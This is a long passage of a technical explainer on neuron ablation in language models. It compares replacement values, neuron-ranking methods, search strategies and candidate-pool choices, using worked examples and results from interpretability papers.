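This neuron is more active on true statements, so zeroing it acts like a strong "false" signal on every prompt. The model will do worse on true statements and may do better on false ones. Mean ablation is milder on the first pair, but on the second it raises the activation on the true statement from 1.2 to 1.5, which strengthens the signal that ablation should remove. The doses are larger for the second pair because the formula divides by a small Δ. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached a dose of 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced set of prompts gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, depending on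 whether the other prompt belongs to the same class.

The researchers found that the effect was roughly linear only for doses between −1 and +1 and levelled off beyond −1, so a dose of 5 doesn't have five times the effect of a dose of 1. They developed the scale to study counterweights, which are downstream components that oppose a neuron's signal in proportion to its strength. They tested it in chat models on a single task with one-word answers.

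λ = 0 may not be the right target for removing a behaviour. If p is a prompt that triggers flattery and p′ is a matched prompt that doesn't, λ = 0 sets the neuron's activation halfway between its values on the two prompts, while the value without flattery is at λ = −1. Partial damping towards the midpoint m gives λ = α, so it can reach any point between +1 and 0 on every pair, but it needs a matched partner for each prompt.

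### Zero against mean in practice

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared zero and mean ablation in reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. They trained six small base models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random seeds each, and muted the neurons with the highest average activation. They measured accuracy as how often the model still scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. Across the 18 combinations of base model and training goal, accuracy was between 48% and 68% with zero ablation and between 7% and 79% with mean ablation. The variance was larger with mean ablation in 17 of the 18 combinations, and they used zero ablation for the rest of their experiments.

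An accuracy of 7% can't be the result of deletion alone. A reward model that had only lost the information it needed would be right about half the time, but this one ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Mean ablation must have caused heavy spoofing here, though it is unclear why. The results for zero ablation look more like deletion, but their stability doesn't prove that zero is neutral, because the same bias could recur with every seed.

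Haider and colleagues also got worse results with means than with zeros. Replacing whole neurons with their means raised Llama's perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 for zeros. Pochinkov and colleagues found the reverse in Mistral, so neither method is always less damaging.

Conclusions about which neurons matter seem to depend less on the replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) muted the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to tasks in one domain. This hurt performance in that domain more than muting other domains' neurons did, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the value from a counterfactual prompt. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) muted coordinates of the residual stream that respond to a grammatical rule.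 This did more damage than muting random coordinates, whether the replacement was zero or the mean.

The choice of replacement matters much more in the keep-only test, which replaces nearly everything, than in the removal test. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing a set of components gave results within seven points of each other with zeros, means and resampled values. When the test kept only those components, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

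### Token positions and weight edits

A researcher also has to decide where in the text to mute. Muting only at the last position is enough for a neuron that acts just before the answer, but it misses neurons that act earlier, such as one that registers the plural at "secretaries" in the agreement example. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) mutes at every position except the first. The first token is an attention sink: many attention heads put most of their weight on it when nothing else is relevant, so a change there can disrupt the whole model. For longer answers, the researcher also has to keep muting at every token the model writes, or the behaviour may return after a few words.

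Zeroing a neuron at all positions can be done by editing the model's weights. The neuron's contribution is hᵢwᵢ, so setting the write vector wᵢ to zero has the same effect as setting hᵢ to zero. In a gated model, so does setting gᵢ or uᵢ to zero. Replacing the activation with a constant c requires zeroing wᵢ and adding c times the old wᵢ to the block's output as a fixed bias. These edits avoid the extra code that resampling, range-based muting and muting at selected positions need while the model runs. However, they also apply to the first token, so the resulting curve may differ from one measured with the attention sink left unmuted.

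Replacing weights with their average differs from mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed 75% or all of the weights in selected matrices of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model. Replacing them with the matrix's mean weight had almost the same effect as replacing them with zeros, because the mean weight is close to zero. A neuron's mean activation can be far from zero, so this result may not apply to mean ablation.

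### What a report has to state

To reproduce a removal curve, another researcher needs to know:

- the replacement formula and its settings, such as α or τ, and preferably the constants themselves;
- the prompts and token positions behind any mean, peak or range;
- for resampling, the number of draws and whether all muted neurons took their values from the same prompt;
- the positions muted, including what happened at the first token and during generation;
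- whether the muting took place at run time or in the weights;
- whether the researcher recomputed the constants as k grew.

Muting neurons in early layers changes the activations in later ones, so a mean measured in the untouched model may be out of date by k = 200. A neuron's activations can also drift out of the range chosen for muting. Redrawing the curve with a different replacement value takes about as much compute as the first run and shows how much of the drop depends on that choice.

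## Ranking the neurons

The Sydney example lists each neuron's contribution to the score, so ranking them is easy. In a real model, researchers have to estimate the contributions, and different estimates can give very different rankings.

The table shows the main methods. In it, p is a prompt that triggers the behaviour, and p′ is a matched prompt that doesn't. B is the behaviour score on one prompt, such as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The vector d is the row for "Yes" in the model's final matrix minus the row for "No". The replacement value for a muted neuron is c. Researchers usually average the scores over many prompts.

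| Ranking | Score of neuron i | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | mean of abs(hᵢ(p)) | one run per prompt |
| Activation difference | mean of hᵢ(p) − mean of hᵢ(p′) | one run per prompt |
| Change in fine-tuning | mean of hᵢ(p) in the fine-tuned model − mean of hᵢ(p) in the base model | one run per prompt in each model |
| Probe weight | abs(βᵢ), where βᵢ is the weight on hᵢ in a classifier that tells p from p′ | one run per prompt, plus training the classifier |
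| Direct effect on the logits | hᵢ(p) × (wᵢ · d) | one run per prompt |
| Activation times gradient | (hᵢ(p) − hᵢ(p′)) × ∂B/∂hᵢ, with the gradient at hᵢ(p) | two runs and one backward pass per pair |
| Integrated gradients | (hᵢ(p) − hᵢ(p′)) × the average of ∂B/∂hᵢ at n points between the two activations | about n backward passes per pair |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | (hᵢ(p) − hᵢ(p′)) × ∂B/∂hᵢ, with parts of the model held constant | two runs and one backward pass per pair |
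| Muting alone | B(p) − B(p; hᵢ = c) | one run per neuron per prompt |

A backward pass works back through the model from B and computes the gradient ∂B/∂hᵢ, the rate at which B changes with hᵢ, for every neuron at once. With 300 pairs, activation times gradient therefore takes 600 runs and 300 backward passes. Muting each neuron alone takes about as many runs as testing every k on a removal curve, nearly 138 million for Llama 3.1 8B.

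### Rankings from activations

Ranking neurons by activation size tends to put general-purpose neurons at the top. These matter for most inputs, so muting them damages the model broadly. The ranking also leaves out the write vector. A neuron with an activation of 5 and a write vector of length 0.1 adds less to the residual stream than one with an activation of 1 and a write vector of length 1.

Subtracting the activation on matched prompts gets rid of neurons that are equally active on both. It still leaves neurons that respond to incidental differences, such as the extra words in a prompt that contains a false claim. A common refinement is the Fisher score, which divides the difference by the spread within each group:

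Fᵢ = |mean hᵢ(p) − mean hᵢ(p′)| / √((σᵢ² + σᵢ′²) / 2)

Here σᵢ and σᵢ′ are the standard deviations of the neuron's activation on the two kinds of prompt. A difference of 0.5 then counts for more if the activation hardly varies among prompts of the same kind.

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version works because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron has an obvious counterpart. However, fine-tuning usually changes the tone, format and length of answers along with the behaviour, and neurons involved in any of these will also score highly. The method can also miss a neuron that was already active in the base model if fine-tuning only changed how later layers use it. Comparing each neuron's own weights before and after fine-tuning requires no prompts, but it can miss the same neurons.

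A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether the user has made a false claim, from the activations. Its weights are an unreliable measure of each neuron's importance. If two neurons carry the same information, training may put all the weight on one of them, and a neuron with small activations needs a large weight to affect the prediction.

All these methods except activation size look for neurons that encode something about the behaviour, and a neuron can do that without causing the behaviour. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the user makes a false claim will rank near the top, because every flattery prompt contains a false claim and the matched prompts don't. But the model may use this neuron to correct the user, so muting it would make the flattery worse. Or later layers may not use it to produce the answer "Yes" or "No".

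Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found neurons of this kind in a two-layer transformer that predicts from 128 numbers whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or rank 1, with about 99% accuracy. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Of the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in the transformer's last MLP block, three are more active on rank-1 curves but push the output towards rank 0. Muting one of them, on the curves where it was active, shifted the average logit difference by only 0.026, whereas the 20 neurons together contribute about 9.7 to that difference on rank-0 curves.

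### Encoding against use

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made an early and influential case for separating the information a model encodes from the information it uses. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons. They ranked these coordinates for grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and number, in three ways:

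- by the weights of a linear probe;
- by a greedy search, which repeatedly added the coordinate that most improved a second classifier, one that assumes bell-shaped activations;
- by the difference in mean activation between, say, masculine and feminine words.

They ran each ranking forwards and backwards, and added a random order as a baseline.

The first test was to train classifiers on only the top k coordinates of each ranking. The greedy ranking did best for small k, and the difference in means usually did worse than the other two. With the same classifier, the forward orders generally beat the random order, and the random order beat the reversed ones. But one classifier sometimes did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking in forward order, partly because the stronger classifier had memorised which words go with which labels. High accuracy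 on the top k coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is good.

When the coordinates were then zeroed in the model itself, the output usually stayed the same until about 400 had been zeroed in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12. The order hardly mattered, and in some cases the reversed ranking worked better than the forward one. After 600 to 700 coordinates had been zeroed, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation.

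Shifting the coordinates worked much better. For a word with label z, they moved each of the top k coordinates towards the average for another label z′:

hᵢ → hᵢ + αᵢ (q(z′)ᵢ − q(z)ᵢ)

Here q(z) is the average representation of words with label z, and αᵢ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest. Shifting 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of the predictions wrong, and in 37% the model chose the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates made 1% of the predictions wrong, and the model never chose the right word in the wrong gender.

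This contrast is better evidence about the intervention than about the ranking. With αᵢ = 1, a typical masculine word would get the feminine average on that coordinate, so αᵢ = 8 goes far past it. αᵢ = 8 is a dose of about −15 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use. The result doesn't show that muting 50 well-chosen neurons can remove a behaviour.

The rankings did matter when coordinates were shifted. All the forward orders beat the random order, and the reversed orders had no effect on the output. The difference in means, which had done worst with classifiers, now usually did best. For Spanish number in layer 12, shifting its top 80 coordinates changed the number and nothing else in 40% of predictions. The figure was 23% for the probe weights with 150 coordinates and 16% for the greedy ranking with 140. Some of the advantage of the difference in means is built in, because each shift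 is proportional to that difference, so the coordinates it ranks highest also move the most. The safer conclusion is that a ranking can do well with a classifier and badly in the model.

### Rankings from estimated effects

A neuron's direct effect is the part of its influence that goes straight from its write vector to the logits, ignoring the final rescaling step. This is all of the influence of a neuron in the last MLP block, but it may be only a small part for a neuron in an early layer, which can act mainly through later layers.

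The activation in the formula matters as much as the weight. When Konda ranked the 512 neurons in the last MLP block by the size of wᵢ · d alone, none of the top ten was among the 100 with the highest Fisher scores. To measure how well the top neurons separated the two kinds of curve, Konda summed their contributions to the logits and computed the AUROC, the probability that a random rank-0 curve scores higher than a random rank-1 curve. With up to five neurons, the AUROC was between 0.501 and 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Adding one particular neuron raised it to 0.883. With 20 neurons it was 0.956, compared with 0.992 for a probe trained on the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores.

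The last comparison is a little unfair, since the probe could learn new weights while the direct-effect sum had to use the model's own. Konda also read the answer from the selected neurons instead of muting them. Still, the first five neurons contribute almost nothing to distinguishing the curves. If a neuron has the same activation on both kinds of curve, a large readout weight only adds a constant to every score. Replacing hᵢ(p) in the formula with hᵢ(p) − hᵢ(p′) gives such a neuron a score of zero.

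Gradients take later layers into account. Activation times gradient estimates the effect of changing hᵢ(p) to hᵢ(p′) by assuming that B changes linearly with hᵢ. The estimate fails when B levels off. Suppose B rises by 2 as hᵢ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the neuron's activation is 3 on p and 0 on p′. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the neuron gets a score of 0, although setting its activation to 0 would lower B by 2.

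Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points along the path. With ten points at 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3.0, the gradient is 2 at the first three and 0 at the rest. The average is therefore 0.6, and the score is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true effect. Arora and colleagues found this method noisier than RelP even with ten backward passes.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but changes how it treats the model's nonlinear steps. The backward pass now treats the attention weights, the divisor in the rescaling step and the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) in SiLU as constants. The forward run stays the same. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the output.

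SiLU shows why this helps. At z ≈ −1.28 its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives no credit to the neurons that feed into z, even though moving z to 0 would change the output from about −0.28 to 0. RelP uses the constant factor, about 0.22, as the slope, and 0.22 × −1.28 recovers the full −0.28. The product of two factors in a gated neuron needs another correction. Multiplying each factor by its gradient counts the full product twice, so RelP halves the gradient through each factor.

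Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, its estimates leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which positions later attention heads draw on. It still did well overall when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts where the model has to name the person who receives something. They compared the estimates with the measured effect of swapping in the activations from the other prompt. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for activation times gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also had the higher correlation in the other seven models, though the gains were smaller for attention outputs.

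Those estimates are for whole MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons, which reduced their count for subject–verb agreement to about 200. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when they had no matched prompts and replaced hᵢ(p′) with zero. This matters for behaviours such as flattery in long conversations, where matched prompts are hard to write.

Muting each neuron alone avoids these approximations, but it has errors of its own. The score depends on the replacement value, and a general-purpose neuron can score highly just because muting it damages the model. Neurons that duplicate each other score close to zero, as with the six that Shilov and colleagues found. Muting every neuron in turn also takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a gradient method to shortlist neurons and then mute only those.

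### An audit of ranking methods

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven rankings by deleting the units each one ranked lowest, which should do little harm if the ranking is right. Their units were the rows of every weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks (1,376,256 rows in Llama 3.1 8B), so only some of them correspond to MLP neurons.

They computed most of the rankings from 128 short texts. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows in one step and measured perplexity on ordinary text. To see how stable each ranking was, they also recomputed it from only 8 of the texts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

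| Ranking | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 |
| Average weight size in the row | – | about 1,050,000 |
| Weight size times input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average output size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 0.965 | 98 |
| Average of the LRP and integrated-gradients ranks | 0.945 | 66 |

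Guessing uniformly among Llama's 128,256 tokens would give a perplexity of 128,256, so the first four rankings left the model worse than uniform guessing. Two of them were also the most stable. Stability is easy to check, but it only shows that more texts wouldn't change the ranking much. A neuron's average output size is easy to estimate from a few texts, whether or not it is related to the neuron's importance.

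On this model, LRP seems to have been good at picking layers but poor at picking rows within them. As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of rows in each layer as LRP had, but chose the rows at random. Perplexity was 459, lower than with LRP's own rows. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, far worse than the 98 with the rows that method chose, so integrated gradients did identify individual rows that the model could do without.

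A removal curve starts from the other end of the ranking, the top, where the methods differed much less. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has a perplexity of 16.5 when intact, zeroing the top 5% of rows raised perplexity to about 387,000 with LRP, 298,000 with average output size and 260,000 with integrated gradients. Zeroing random rows raised it to about 15,000. Average output size therefore found important rows about as well as the gradient methods did. This is weak evidence that it would work well for removing a behaviour, because the test measured importance for text in general, and a researcher wants to leave the rows that matter most for that intact.

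### Signed and absolute order

The Sydney example used absolute order, which ranks neurons by the size of their contribution and ignores its sign. Signed order puts the most positive contribution first and the most negative last:

| k | Absolute order: neuron muted | Margin | Signed order: neuron muted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |
| 1 | +2.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
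| 3 | +1.2 | 1.3 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| 4 | +0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −1.6 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Muting the first two neurons, ranked by signed contribution, is enough to make the model stop agreeing that Sydney is the capital. If the same contributions in the same model are ranked by absolute value instead, the margin never falls below zero.

Both curves end at 0.5 because the same six neurons are muted by then. A researcher who uses signed order should stop at the last supporting neuron, here at k = 4, because muting the suppressor neurons as well undoes the removal.

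Absolute order makes more sense for the keep-only test, which aims to reproduce the full model's score, because suppressor neurons contribute to that score. Activation size, the Fisher score and the absolute weights of a probe are never negative, so ranking by them can't separate supporting neurons from suppressors. The sign of an activation difference doesn't help either. The three neurons in Konda's transformer, for example, were more active on rank-1 curves but pushed the output towards rank 0.

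In signed order, an estimate with the wrong sign can put a strong suppressor near the top. Mixing up sign conventions can do the same. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define a component's effect as the score after the swap minus the score before it, the reverse of the convention in the table above. Their supporting components have negative scores, so sorting all components from high to low would mute the suppressors first.

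### One ranking for all prompts or one for each

Suppose one neuron adds 3.0 to the margin on one flattery prompt in ten and nothing on the others, while a second adds 0.4 on every prompt. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second ranks higher. But on the prompts where the first neuron is active, muting it removes far more of the margin than muting the second.

A neuron's positive and negative contributions can also cancel in the average. A neuron that adds 2.0 on half the prompts and subtracts 2.0 on the other half averages zero. Averaging absolute values would put it near the top of the ranking, but muting it would reduce flattery on half the prompts and increase it on the rest.

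Ranking the neurons separately for each prompt avoids both problems and usually gives smaller counts, but the counts are for different sets of neurons. If 12 neurons are enough on each of 100 prompts, the union of those sets could contain anywhere from 12 to 1,200 neurons. Li and Subramani found that most neurons that score highly on one prompt don't score highly on most others, which suggests that the union can be much larger than 12. A per-prompt ranking is useful for explaining a single answer, but permanently removing a behaviour from a model requires one fixed set.

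Arora and colleagues used both approaches. For subject–verb agreement, they averaged the scores over their training pairs. For the questions about state capitals, they ranked neurons for each question and kept those whose score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five largest logits. That rule is also signed, since it excludes neurons with negative scores.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. They ranked the 37,888 neurons in two MLP blocks by activation difference times gradient, once using pairs of prompts that differ in the first number and once using pairs that differ in the second. The two top-20 lists shared 12 neurons, while two random lists would share about 0.01 on average.

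A test of the 12 shared neurons used other prompts and replaced the model's internal representation of a number with one from a different prompt, which normally changed the model's answer. Holding the 12 neurons at their old values made the answer change much less often. The overlap is strong evidence that these neurons take part in the comparison in general. But each list had eight neurons that the other lacked, even though the prompts differed only in which number changed. For a behaviour as varied as flattery, a researcher should expect less overlap and would do well to compare rankings from different kinds of prompt before averaging them.

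### Greedy and beam search

All the rankings in the table score every neuron once, in the untouched model, and those scores can go out of date as muting proceeds. Greedy search scores the neurons again after each removal. It mutes the neuron that lowers B most, tests every remaining neuron with that one muted, mutes the best of those, and so on. Sager and colleagues used a search of this kind on their small arithmetic networks. (Arora and colleagues also call their selection greedy, but they take the k highest scores from a single ranking.)

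With n candidates and k removals, greedy search takes nk − k(k − 1)/2 tests. Removing 20 neurons from a shortlist of 500 takes 9,810 tests, or about 2.9 million runs with 300 prompts per test. Starting from all the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 2.75 billion runs. A faster version recomputes a gradient ranking after each removal. For 20 removals, this takes about 20 times as much compute as ranking once, and it reintroduces the errors of the gradient method.

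Greedy search can still miss the smallest set. Suppose neurons X and Y duplicate each other, so that either one can do the work of both, and neuron Z acts on its own:

| Neurons muted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| X | 2.9 |
| Y | 2.9 |
| Z | 2.0 |
| X and Y | −0.5 |
| X and Z | 1.9 |
| Y and Z | 1.9 |
| X, Y and Z | −1.5 |

Greedy search mutes Z first because muting Z alone has the largest effect. It then mutes X and Y, and the score falls below zero only once all three are muted, although muting just X and Y would have been enough.

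Beam search keeps several sets at each step instead of one. With a beam width of 2, it keeps {Z} and either {X} or {Y} after the first step. It then tries adding each remaining neuron to each set and finds {X, Y} at −0.5, which reaches the target with two neurons. A beam width of k takes roughly k times as much computation as greedy search.

The example favours beam search because it has only three neurons. In a pool of hundreds, many neurons would have a larger effect alone than X or Y, so a narrow beam would drop both after the first step. A wider beam helps, but only checking every set guarantees finding the smallest one. Antverg and Belinkov point out that choosing the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

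Beam search also complicates the removal curve. In the example, the best single neuron is Z, but the best pair is X and Y. Plotting the best score at each k gives 3.0, 2.0 and −0.5, so no single order of muting produces that curve. To get a proper removal curve, the researcher has to take the final set and mute its members in order on new prompts. In the example, this gives 3.0, 2.9 and −0.5.

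## Choosing the candidate pool and its size

Greedy search over all the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B would take billions of runs, so researchers usually search a shortlist, the candidate pool. They choose its size, N, separately from k, the number of neurons muted. If N is 500 and k is 20, the other 480 candidates stay active. Neurons outside the pool stay active at every k, however much they contribute to the behaviour. Each removal curve varies k while holding N fixed, so changing N can produce a different curve.

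### Ways of forming a pool

| Pool | Neurons in it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | all MLP neurons in the model | too many to mute one at a time |
| Chosen layers | all neurons in some of the layers | misses neurons in the other layers |
| Share of every layer | for example, the top 1% in each layer | includes weak neurons from irrelevant layers |
| Global top N | the N highest scores in the whole model | may come mostly from a few layers |
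| Overlap | neurons near the top of two different lists | misses neurons that only one score detects |
| Filtered list | any of the above, minus general-purpose neurons | may lose neurons that also support the behaviour |

Arora and colleagues could rank every MLP neuron because they used RelP. Muting candidates one at a time requires a shorter list. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), for example, describes a pool of the 100 sparse autoencoder features (not neurons) with the highest gradient-based scores, plus any tied with the hundredth. The researchers then muted each feature and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output. They couldn't have estimated this divergence from its gradient at the intact model, which is zero for every feature because the divergence is at its minimum there. A gradient-based shortlist needs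 a different measure, such as the log-probability of the expected token.

A score that is quick to compute can miss relevant neurons. Shilov and colleagues scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. To check this score, they used it to rank the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B on addition prompts. Earlier work had used a slower method to identify 28 neurons in that layer that do addition, and only 17 of them were in the top 40. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 contained 14 of 15 known neurons. If the earlier lists are right, a pool of 40 misses only one weekday neuron but more than a third of the addition neurons.

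Among scores that take little compute, activation size did much worse than activation times gradient. In a smaller run of the same project, groups of neurons found with activation times gradient passed the removal and keep-only tests on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.7% for groups found with activation size. Activation size did no better than a control that shuffled neurons between groups at random, which passed on 2.9%.

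Researchers often leave out particular layers because muting them damages the model broadly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) excluded the first MLP block from a small circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, an open model with 16 layers. Replacing that block's activations at the subject with their means lowered the average log-probability of the correct verb by 0.82, which more than halves its probability. Doing the same in layer 5 had almost no effect.

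Early layers can also dominate a pool if candidates are scored by the damage their removal causes. *ScopeSAE* (2026) compares ways of choosing among whole layers. When it scored layers by the damage from zeroing their full state, every selection was the earliest candidate layer, because all later computation depends on it. The selections spread across all the candidates when the score instead measured the damage from removing only what each layer adds to the residual stream. Muting a neuron also removes only what that neuron adds, so this bias should be weaker for neurons.

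Taking a fixed number of neurons from each layer prevents any one layer from dominating the pool. Shilov and colleagues took the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. They left out the last two layers because the scores there were less concentrated on a few neurons. A cap per layer is looser, because a layer can supply no neurons at all. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which looks for language-specific neurons, uses a global top-k list with an optional cap of this kind.

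The choice between a global list and a per-layer quota can matter more than the ranking. *FN-Prune* (2026) removed half the experts, which are blocks of neurons that a model switches on selectively, from the model OLMoE. Perplexity was above 2,300 when a global list decided how many experts each layer lost, but only in the tens with a fixed number per layer. The researchers therefore held the number per layer constant when they compared rankings. Pruning aims to do as little damage as possible, whereas ablation here aims to remove a behaviour, but the same precaution makes sense because a better curve might otherwise come from the pool and not from the ranking.

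To filter out general-purpose neurons, Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that ranked in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They found 17 of these "always on" neurons. Another method is to subtract one list from another. Tanwar and Atanasova divided the neurons in their reward models into helpful-only, harmless-only and shared sets, and muted each set separately. For flattery, a researcher could subtract the neurons that score highly on neutral prompts. However, a filtered pool would leave out any neuron that is important on neutral prompts but also contributes a lot to flattery.

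### How pool size changes the curve

Suppose a researcher working on the Sydney example, where the margin starts at 3.0, forms the pool from the N largest contributions, ignoring their signs, and then mutes the supporting neurons in that pool from strongest to weakest:

| N | Neuron added to the pool | Lowest margin within the pool | Neurons muted to get below 0 | Margin with the whole pool muted |
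|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | 1.0 | never below 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.0 | never below 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | +1.2 | −0.2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | +0.9 | −1.1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | +0.5 | −1.6 | 2 | 0.5 |

With a pool of two, the margin can't fall below 1.0, because the second neuron is a suppressor and the pool leaves out the supporting neuron that contributes +1.2. A curve from this pool would flatten above the threshold, and the researcher might conclude that muting neurons can't remove the behaviour. Adding the missing neuron as a third candidate lets the margin fall to −0.2. Larger pools lower the minimum further, but the removal count stays at 2.

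The count settles cleanly in this example because the contributions are exact. In practice they are estimated, and a larger pool can also make the count less accurate because more irrelevant neurons can outrank supporting ones by chance. Suppose each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and a supporting neuron has an estimated contribution of 3σ. About 0.135% of irrelevant neurons will score higher than that by chance, which is one or two neurons among 1,024 randomly chosen ones, but about 620 among all the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. If the researcher mutes those 620 first, the curve stays nearly flat while they are muted, and the removal count is far too high. Real errors are less uniform, since many neurons are barely active and have estimates close to zero.

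Using the same estimates to cut the list to the top 1,024 doesn't solve the problem, because neurons that scored highly by chance stay in the pool. Choosing the pool on one set of prompts and ranking it on another helps, as does ranking it with a different kind of score.

General-purpose neurons are rarer, but muting them can do much more damage. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), researchers muted the neurons associated with each of 16 constructs, such as "try", and compared the rise in loss with that from muting 320 random sets of the same size. In the fully trained model, muting the chosen neurons did more damage than muting any of the random sets for only eight constructs. For the other eight, it did more damage than the average random set, but at least one random set matched or exceeded it. A few random sets had included neurons that much of the model depended on. The larger the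 pool, the more likely it is to contain such neurons.

A poorly chosen pool can also look well chosen if it is large and the test is a classifier's accuracy. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) trained classifiers to predict from selected MLP neurons whether a model was about to give a false answer. Random neurons did about as well as the selected ones when the sets were large, and selection helped mainly when the set was very small.

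A per-layer quota changes which neurons are available even if N stays the same. Suppose the Sydney neurons worth +2.0, +1.2 and +0.9 are in one layer, and those worth +0.5, −0.6 and −1.5 are in another. In signed order, a global top four contains all the supporting neurons, so the margin can fall to −1.6. With a quota of two per layer, the −0.6 neuron replaces the +0.9 one, and the margin can't fall below −0.7. Muting two neurons is enough to get the margin below zero with either pool. But if the threshold were −1, the global pool would reach it after three neurons and the quota pool never would. A quota is more useful when the quick-to-compute score undervalues certain layers, as the direct effect on the logits does with early layers.

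When the same score determines both the pool and the order of muting, pool size only affects where the curve ends. For example, a top-100 pool and a top-1,000 pool give identical curves up to k = 100. The curves can differ earlier if the researcher re-ranks the pool with a better score or uses a greedy search that tests every remaining candidate.

Pools can be compared only if they all use the same floor. If the floor is the score with the whole pool muted, it changes with N. For the pool of two in the table, the floor would be 2.5. Muting the strongest neuron lowers the margin to 1.0, which gives a retention of (1.0 − 2.5) / (3.0 − 2.5) = −3. A negative retention implies that the behaviour is more than gone, but the model still agrees that Sydney is the capital.

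### Agreement neurons in Pythia

Yao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how much the lower part of a long list matters. They used sentences such as "The guard near the doctors". The score, the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged 3.48 in the fully trained Pythia-1B. They ranked neurons with RelP and then checked how much the list depended on details of the method:

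| Change to the ranking | Neurons shared in the top 50 | Neurons shared in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use activation differences between matched prompts | 50 | 944 |
| Include effects that pass through later MLP blocks | 42 | 356 |
| Use integrated gradients | 44 | not reported |

Including indirect effects hardly changed the top of the list but replaced about two thirds of the top 1,024 neurons. The two lists still shared 356 neurons, while two random lists of that length would share fewer than ten.

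The two versions of the 1,024-neuron pool had similar effects despite their different members. Replacing the activations of either pool and the relevant attention heads with their means removed 95 to 98% of the agreement score. The top 16 neurons alone accounted for more than half of what the whole pool added beyond the effect of the heads. Most of the roughly 1,000 other neurons must therefore have contributed very little each, so it didn't matter much which of them were in the pool.

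The researchers also built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They started from 21 candidate neurons rather than the pool of 1,024. Some candidates came from the RelP ranking, and others were picked by hand because their write vectors pointed along a direction that represents grammatical number. The researchers then removed, one at a time, three neurons that made little difference. All 18 remaining neurons are in the top 35 of both RelP rankings and of the integrated-gradients ranking, so a pool of 35 would have contained them all. This is partly circular because RelP helped choose the candidates.

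Five of the 18 are suppressor neurons, which the researchers kept to describe the mechanism. Muting all five raised the agreement score by 24.7%, to about 4.3. So even a pool of 35 contained at least five neurons that someone trying to remove agreement should leave active.

Muting the whole circuit lowered the score from 3.48 to 0.76. Much of that drop came from the attention head, since muting it alone lowered the score to 1.15. Muting the head and all of the neurons in the 14 MLP blocks the researchers had searched, about 115,000 neurons, lowered the score to 0.58, only a little below the 0.76 from muting the circuit.

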